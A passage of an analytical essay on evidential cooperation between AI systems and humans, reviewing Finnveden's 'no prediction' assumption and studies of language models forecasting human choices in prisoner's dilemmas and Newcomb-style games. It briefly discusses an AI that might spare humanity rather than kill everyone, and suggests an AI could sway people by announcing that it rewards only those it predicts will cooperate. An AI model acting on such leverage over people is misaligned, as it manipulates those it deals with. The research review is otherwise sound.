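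The reason to help is weakest at the top of the line. A system that knows nobody is above it has no evidential reason to help anyone below, and the system just below it can work this out if it knows its own position. Oesterheld describes a similar problem for civilisations of different strengths. A strong civilisation that doesn't know its rank has a reason to spare a weaker one, but the strongest loses this reason once it knows its rank, unless it has already committed itself or is updateless.

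The nearest published version of the third-party argument, which works differently, is in *Implications of ECL*. Finnveden suggests there that an AI might leave humanity a solar system instead of killing everyone if distant agents wanted civilisations like ours to survive. The AI would be trading with those agents, and treating humans well would be its side of the trade. Humans wouldn't need to influence anybody, and it wouldn't matter how well the AI could predict them. But the distant agents would have to value the survival of such civilisations more than other things the AI could do for them with the same resources. The AI would also need enough influence on agents whose goals differ from its own, and DiGiovanni doubts that such influence is common.

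### What an agent can learn without losing influence

In the button game, Alice would benefit from knowing more about who can influence whom. Finnveden considers a version where each influence of 0.5 is really an even chance of complete influence or none, independently for each of the three links. An agent can pay 10 cents to find out which it is for any one link. Alice might use this to avoid wasting a dollar. The table shows what she can expect from three policies, assuming her choice of policy is evidence about Bob's whenever she has influence over him.

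| Alice's policy | Expected cost | Expected receipts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Carol without checking | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay Carol only if Alice can influence Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Pay Carol only if Carol can influence Alice | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Alice does better to check whether Carol can influence her than whether she can influence Bob, even though her influence on Bob is her only reason to pay anyone. If she checks her influence on Bob and he has the same policy, he pays her only when he can influence Carol, so she receives half as much. If she checks Carol's influence on her instead, the corresponding policy for Bob is to pay Alice only when she can influence him. She loses nothing by this, because when she can't influence him, her choice is no evidence about his. Finnveden finds it "quite wild" that agents in this position should investigate who can influence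 them and needn't investigate whom they can influence.

An AI in a circle with a human would therefore want to know whether her choice is evidence about its own. It should be careful how it finds out, because some information destroys the influence it is trying to measure.

Suppose Alice has already decided to pay and wants to estimate Carol's influence on her. If she takes her decision into account, the probability that she pays is 1 whether Carol pays or keeps her money, so the difference is zero. If Alice had decided to keep her money, both probabilities would be 0 and the difference would again be zero. An agent who takes her own decision into account will always conclude that nobody can influence her, and so will never have a reason to pay.

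Finnveden rules out the harmful kinds of information with what he calls the "no prediction" assumption. Let O be anything Alice might observe, apart from her own choice and its effects. The assumption requires that, for any two acts X and Y that Carol might choose between,

P(O given that Carol does X) = P(O given that Carol does Y)

where the probabilities are Carol's own from before anyone observes anything. In other words, Carol's choice must not be connected with anything Alice sees before choosing. Finnveden also assumes that choices are correlated only because the agents might be reasoning in similar ways.

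Under this assumption, other evidence leaves Carol's influence unchanged on average, as in the earlier case of learning how a woman reasons. Finnveden's proof is short. Suppose Alice runs a test that comes out either true or false. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(Alice pays given that Carol pays) = P(true given that Carol pays) × P(Alice pays given that Carol pays and the test is true) + P(false given that Carol pays) × P(Alice pays given that Carol pays and the test is false)

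The same equation holds with "keeps" in place of "pays" for Carol. Because the result of the test isn't connected with her choice, P(true given that Carol pays) and P(true given that Carol keeps) are both just P(true), and likewise for false. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

Carol's influence before the test = P(true) × (her influence if the test is true) + P(false) × (her influence if the test is false)

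For example, a test might have a 20% chance of raising her influence from 0.5 to 0.9 and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.4. The average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, as before. Alice can use such a test to decide whether to help Carol more or less, but she can't expect it to make her neglect Carol.

The proof doesn't cover Alice's own decision, because that decision is connected with Carol's. If Carol's influence is 0.5, Alice might be 75% likely to pay when Carol pays and 25% likely when Carol keeps. Alice's decision is then a kind of test whose result depends on what Carol does.

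A forecast of a human's choice also violates the "no prediction" assumption, which requires the AI to be equally likely to forecast payment whether or not the woman is going to pay. If its forecasts are 90% accurate, it has a 90% chance of forecasting payment when she is going to pay and a 10% chance when she isn't. An AI that predicts humans therefore violates the assumption in nearly every game it plays with them, so Finnveden's results don't directly apply to it.

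In Newcomb's problem, one of his own examples, an agent probably wants to know how good the predictor is, because this tells her how much influence she has over the contents of the box. Similarly, if a woman pays only when she forecasts that the AI will pay, the AI needs to know how accurate her forecasts are, so the advice to investigate only who can influence you would be wrong for that AI.

### Whose estimate of the influence?

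The circle also requires the agents to have compatible beliefs about who can influence whom. Whether the AI should pay the woman depends on what the AI thinks about its influence on the third party and what he thinks about his influence on her. Finnveden notes that if influence is only a matter of what each agent believes, it isn't clear why their estimates should agree.

Agreement about influence may be harder to reach than agreement about ordinary forecasts. An AI that forecasts badly will find out, because people do things it didn't expect. But to estimate its influence on the third party, the AI must compare what he would do if it paid with what he would do if it kept its money, and only one of these can happen in any one game. Suppose the AI thinks that paying would raise the chance that he pays by 20 percentage points, so it keeps its money. He thinks the increase would have been 60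 points, and he would have been glad to cooperate. His choice can't show which of them was right. Two excellent forecasters could therefore go on disagreeing about influence and missing chances to cooperate.

Their disagreement can matter only while the AI is unsure what the other party will do. If it is certain that the woman will pay, it must expect her to pay given each act it regards as possible, so every method of estimating its influence on her gives zero. The problem arises with the third party, whose choice the AI doesn't know.

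One reply is that agents estimate each influence using general methods for judging how similar reasoners behave, and they can test these methods on many questions that have answers. Two agents who disagree could compare their methods' records and adopt the one that has done better, or combine the two. This should remove many disagreements, but two methods could do equally well on every question with an answer and still give different answers about what would have happened in a game where the AI kept its money.

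An AI that has played many similar games can also compare those in which it paid with those in which it kept. If it has always kept, it has nothing to compare, so it might occasionally pay as an experiment. But a random payment is no evidence about people who reason as the AI does, just as the coin-flipping of Hofstadter's friend was no evidence about the other nineteen. The experiment would show whether others respond to the AI's payments, but not how often they pay when the AI pays because of an argument.

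Another suggestion is that the agents could create a link between their choices instead of relying on a similarity they happen to have. They could agree to follow a common procedure, such as an arbitrator's ruling, before they know what it will recommend. They would then need to understand the arbitrator but not each other's minds. This suits an AI and humans better than distant civilisations, because the AI and humans can talk to each other first. However, an AI that can forecast whether a particular woman will obey the ruling still faces the original problem, unless it has bound itself to obey or she can respond to what it does.

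Formal work has mostly left this disagreement out. Treutlein's game-theoretic model of ECL gives all players the same prior beliefs, and he says that relaxing this assumption is an important task for future work. He uses dependency equilibria, in which the players share one belief about how their choices are correlated and each player's act is the best news according to that belief. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is one such equilibrium. But by the formula at the start of this section, a shared belief about two players' choices can't give one of them influence and the other none. To represent an AI that has forecast a human who hasn't forecast it, the model would have to include what the AI has learned about the human's choice and the human's lack of similar information about the AI's.

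## Language models that forecast human choices

In the pay-1-give-3 game, if there is an even chance that the AI and a person reason alike, the AI's evidential reason to cooperate disappears once its forecast of the person's choice is about 82% accurate. No published study seems to report how often a leading model correctly predicts what a particular person does in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which is the figure needed to tell whether today's systems are that accurate. Researchers have measured related abilities, such as how well models predict a person's next choice in a long experiment or the share of people who will cooperate.

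### Centaur

The best-known attempt to predict individual choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They built it by further training Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Each training record is a plain-English transcript of everything one participant saw and did.

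Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They scored it by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice a person made, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models.

These scores translate roughly into accuracies. If every choice were between two options, a forecaster that was always equally confident would score 0.44 if it was right 84% of the time and 0.56 if it was right 75% of the time. Centaur therefore seems to be close to the 82% threshold, but on much easier problems than a one-shot dilemma. The experiments are mostly about learning and decision-making, such as choosing repeatedly between two slot machines, and Centaur predicts each choice using all of the participant's earlier ones, which don't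 exist in a one-shot game.

Centaur did less well in a strategic setting. In an earlier study, participants had tried to predict other players' choices in four economic games. Binz and colleagues gave Centaur the same task, and it predicted human players correctly 64% of the time, but artificial agents with matching statistics only 35% of the time. The human participants had also predicted human players more accurately than the artificial agents.

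For an AI with an s of 0.5, an independent forecast that is 64% accurate lowers the AI's evidential influence d only from 0.50 to 0.47, so EDT still recommends paying. At these payoffs, such a forecast would change the decision only if s were between 0.33 and about 0.36.

### Individuals and averages

A forecast can be nearly 64% accurate by predicting the same choice for everyone. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, 37% of people cooperated when they didn't know the other player's choice, so predicting that everyone would defect would have been right 63% of the time. That forecast gives no new information to an AI that already knows the cooperation rate, so it doesn't change d. The 82% threshold doesn't apply here because it assumes a forecast is equally accurate for people who pay and people who keep, while this one is right about every defector and wrong about every cooperator.

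A more capable AI that knew only the rules of the game still couldn't do better than 63% here, because it couldn't tell the cooperators from the defectors. It would need information about the particular person. Binz and colleagues say their data largely lack such information, and they hope to add details like age and personality, along with more economic games.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, a 2025 study, found that language models estimated average ratings of social norms more accurately than nearly all individual participants.

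Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested both kinds of prediction by comparing 120 pairs of open-weight models. Each pair was a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version of it, trained further to give responses people approve of. The researchers gave each model the rules of a game and the play so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice.

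To test predictions of individual decisions, Shapira and colleagues used 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, including 1,950 by 195 people who each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The base model predicted better than its aligned counterpart in 213 of 235 comparisons. They think alignment shifts a model's predictions towards behavior that people endorse and away from behavior such as bluffing and retaliation.

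For one-shot games, the study used about 93,000 decisions in 2,416 games, and the aligned model did better in 57 of 71 pairs. But it compared the model's probability for each option with the share of people who chose that option. The study therefore covers predictions of individuals only in repeated games, while the argument about screening off depends on predictions of individuals in one-shot games.

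Shapira and colleagues measure success by correlation, and they excluded pairs of models if neither model's predictions had a correlation of at least 0.3 with what people did. For a yes-or-no forecast, when half of people choose each option, a correlation of 0.3 means 65% accuracy, and 82% accuracy would require a correlation of 0.64. This conversion doesn't work for the one-shot games, where the correlation is with the share of people choosing each option. Nash equilibrium predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with those shares, although they don't distinguish one person from another.

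### Predicting people without resembling them

Whether a forecast matters also depends on how similar the AI is to the person, and a model can predict people well without being much like them. Several critics think this is true of Centaur.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, use a simple task to explain how this can happen. A participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap without warning halfway through. People usually notice and change machines after several tries. Because they rarely switch, a rule that predicts they will repeat their last choice is right most of the time. But if the rule plays the game itself, it tends to stay with the first machine.

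Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted choices in this task better than the original Llama did, though those choices came from a standard learning model rather than from real people. But when Namazova and colleagues let it play on its own, it adapted less well after the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. The two groups disagree about another slot-machine task. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored about as much as people when it played alone, while Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it didn't explore more when it had more turns left.

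Other critics point to more obvious differences. They found that Centaur could recall far too many digits and respond faster than any human (O'Grady, 2025). *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur reads the beginning of a story about somebody in an experiment and predicts how the story continues, rather than taking part in the experiment itself.

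None of this makes Centaur's forecasts worse. Its simulated choices may also be useful for studying people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used them to develop theories in fifty experiments, then tested the theories in ten experiments with real participants. But if the critics are right, an AI of this kind might have an s below one third. It would then have no evidential reason to pay even without a forecast, so its skill at prediction would make no difference.

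General-purpose models also tend to play differently from people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve of them. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, people offer 40% on average, and only one model matched this. In a game where players contribute to a shared pot, people usually contribute less over time. Only one model did the same, and seven contributed more at the end than at the start.

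A model can reproduce the overall pattern of people's choices without matching how individuals behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared nine open-weight models with people who had played a prisoner's dilemma in a large network. The selected model reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later levelling off. But its simulated players varied less than people did and responded differently to their neighbours' cooperation.

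These comparisons don't measure s directly. A model could cooperate twice as often as people and still be more likely to cooperate in the games where people do. Measuring s requires matching the model's choices with people's choices game by game.

### People who think an AI has predicted them

People may also choose differently because they think an AI is predicting them. *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with a small-stakes version of Newcomb's problem, in four online studies with 1,305 participants between February 2025 and March 2026.

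In the main task, box A always held 1 dollar. Box B held 3 dollars if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants knew the contents were already fixed. Other participants heard instead that a random device had decided what was in box B. The table shows how many people in each group took only box B, giving up the sure dollar.

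| | Told that an AI predicted them | Told that a random device decided |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (200 people) | 41% | 26% |
| Study 2, no contact with the device or AI | 45% | 15% |
| Study 2, after trying the device or chatting with the AI | 42% | 15% |

Study 2 had 601 participants. Across both studies, the AI story multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39. But no AI predicted anything in either study, and in Study 1 the supposed prediction was always that the participant would take only box B. People who took both boxes therefore got 4 dollars, while people who gave up the sure dollar got 3.

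EDT recommends taking only box B if the AI's predictions are right more than two thirds of the time. This is the same threshold as in the pay-1-give-3 game, because a participant here also gives up 1 dollar for a better chance of getting 3. In Study 2, the groups who heard about an AI estimated its accuracy at 62% or 63% on average, so a typical participant who followed EDT would have taken both boxes.

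Some participants may have believed the AI was more accurate than that. But those who gave up the dollar did not rate it significantly more accurate than those who took both boxes did, which suggests that many of them weren't weighing the evidence as EDT would. Naito and Shirado propose that people's choices also depend on how far they expect to act as they had anticipated. The model that best fits their data mixes causal and evidential reasoning, though it fits only slightly better than a purely evidential one.

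One participant reasoned that an accurate AI would reward only a full commitment to box B, which is evidential reasoning. Others gave explanations that fit neither theory. They thought the AI would expect them to play it safe and take both boxes, so they took only box B. If they had been right about the AI, box B would have been empty and they would have received nothing.

The effect also appears when humans make the prediction. In Study 3, 303 people read about everyday versions of the problem. In one, a company offers a job only to candidates it predicts won't interview elsewhere, and it has already decided when another company invites the candidate to interview. Across the stories, people gave up the sure gain in 27% of cases when an AI made the prediction, 37% when human experts did, and 11% when there was no prediction.

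In Study 4, people played five rounds and saw the result of each. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, the share who took only box B fell from about half to 31%. The AI's accuracy therefore rose from 49% to 69%, although it had learned nothing. Naito and Shirado describe this effect as self-fulfilling. A simpler explanation for much of the change is that people who keep finding box B empty have good reason to take the guaranteed dollar.

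Nobody else benefits when a participant in these studies gives up the dollar, so the studies don't test cooperation. But they suggest that an AI could influence some people by announcing that it pays only the people it predicts will pay. An AI that follows CDT could also make this announcement, since it would affect what people do. The reciprocity discussed earlier requires people to predict the AI, whereas these participants were only reacting to a prediction about themselves.

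### How models treat copies, other models and humans

An evidential reason to cooperate matters in practice only if AI systems act on it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which all three earlier models tested were at least as cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma as a typical human player. But Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that more recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reason at length before answering.

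This can change when a model has reason to think that the other player will choose as it does. Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. In controlled experiments, the models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with players they recognised as themselves. Their apparent preference for themselves therefore seems to have depended more on the correlation they inferred than on the other player's identity. If the same is true when the other player is human, models might cooperate with people they believe reason as they do, and stop if they learn that those people don't.

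Cuhel and colleagues also tried to predict the models' behaviour. After observing a model in only five to ten scenarios, their method explained about half of the variation in how it behaved in new ones (an average R² of 0.51). This matters to people who might cooperate with an AI only if they expect it to cooperate, though an average over many scenarios doesn't show how well the method could predict a single choice.

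*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) studies prediction in games where the players' interests partly conflict and they can influence each other only acausally, without communication or any other causal contact. In a comment on another researcher's experiment, Chan notes that some recent models think about superrationality, which seems to help them avoid defecting against identical copies of themselves. He warns that this isn't enough for cooperation between different models, because a model that assumes others will reason as it does can be exploited by models that reason differently. He sees some evidence that GPT-5 has this weakness.

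Prediction can therefore help a superrational model identify which players share its reasoning. As in the earlier case where the AI learns how a woman thinks, this is useful as long as the model doesn't also learn what the other player will choose.

Different models do not reliably give the same answers, even when that is the task. In *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal experiment with 75 short prompts, five models had to match each other's answers without communicating. GPT-5 did best, averaging 1.84 matches per prompt out of a possible four. The models did well on prompts like "A capital in Europe", where Paris is an obvious choice, but less well on more open-ended ones.

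Training can also change how a model reasons about its copies. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment with Kimi K2.6. During reinforcement learning, the model produces several attempts at a task, and training makes the more successful ones more likely. In a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, an attempt that defects scores higher than one that cooperates with the same twin, so training makes defection more likely, along with the causal reasoning that led to it. After training, Kimi's answers to abstract questions also favoured causal decision theory more than before. A model trained this way could lose its evidential reason to cooperate with humans without learning to predict them.

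### A direct test

None of these studies measures how much evidence a model's choice gives about a person's choice once the model has forecast it. A direct test would need three facts about each game: what the person chose, how likely the model thought she was to pay, and what the model itself chose when it played the same game. Researchers could then fit an equation such as

log-odds that she pays = a + b × (log-odds in the model's forecast) + c × (1 if the model pays, 0 if it keeps)

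If the forecast screens off the model's choice, c is zero, and adding the choice to the forecast does not improve predictions of new people's behaviour. If c is clearly positive, the model's choice contains information about people that the forecast lacks.

The test wouldn't have to be very large. In the earlier case, s is 0.5 and an independent forecast is 90% accurate. When the woman is forecast to pay, she does so 96% of the time if the AI also pays and 75% of the time if it keeps. If the AI pays in half of its games, about 300 games would make this difference more than three times its standard error.

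But the model would have to pay in some games and keep its money in others. A model that always defects, as recent ones tend to do in one-shot dilemmas, gives researchers nothing to compare. Researchers would also need to ask for the forecast and the choice both in the same conversation and in separate ones, because making a forecast can change what a model does. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a method in which a model predicts the other player's move before choosing its own, which significantly improved coordination.

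Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model's answer in the participant's position adds anything to its forecast of what a human would do. Shapira and colleagues came closest. They used two prompts for the same bargaining and negotiation decisions, one that put the model in the participant's position and one that asked it to predict a human's choice. They used the answers to compare base models with aligned ones, and did not test whether the first answer adds anything to the second.

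### What a correlation would leave open

Even if someone ran the test and found a clear correlation, a model couldn't simply use that number as its d, because the correlation might come from something the model already knows when it chooses.

Suppose cooperating requires a small sacrifice in half of the games and a large one in the other half. People and the model each cooperate 80% of the time when the sacrifice is small and 20% when it is large. Within each kind of game, the model's choice is independent of the person's. Over all the games, though, people cooperate 68% of the time when the model cooperates and 32% when it doesn't. The difference is 0.36, just above the threshold of one third.

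A model that has these cooperation rates should ignore the 0.36. It can see whether a player gives up little by cooperating in the game it is playing, so its own choice is no further evidence about the other player, and d is zero. A good forecast would already account for how much a player gives up by cooperating, but if it did so only partly, c could be positive for the same reason.

Now suppose the model can see the price but doesn't know how it affects people and hasn't yet worked out its own response. Its decision is then a clue to how others respond to the same price, and d could really be 0.36. The right value of d depends on what the model has worked out by the time it chooses, and the records from the games don't show this because they are the same in both cases.

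Having the model play exactly the same game many times would not avoid this problem. If the prompt never changes, the model's choice varies only because its answers are sampled at random, and that variation has no connection with what a person does.

The correlation in the recorded games also may not hold once the model learns the result of the test. If the model then pays because the test found a correlation, it is paying for a reason it didn't have in those games. Researchers could tell the model the result, let it play with new people and measure the correlation again, but learning the new result would give the model another new reason.

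Finding no correlation also wouldn't settle whether a model's choice is evidence about people's choices. If a model and a group of people all kept their money because of the same argument, the records would contain no correlation, but the model would still have to estimate what those people would probably have done if the argument had led it to pay.
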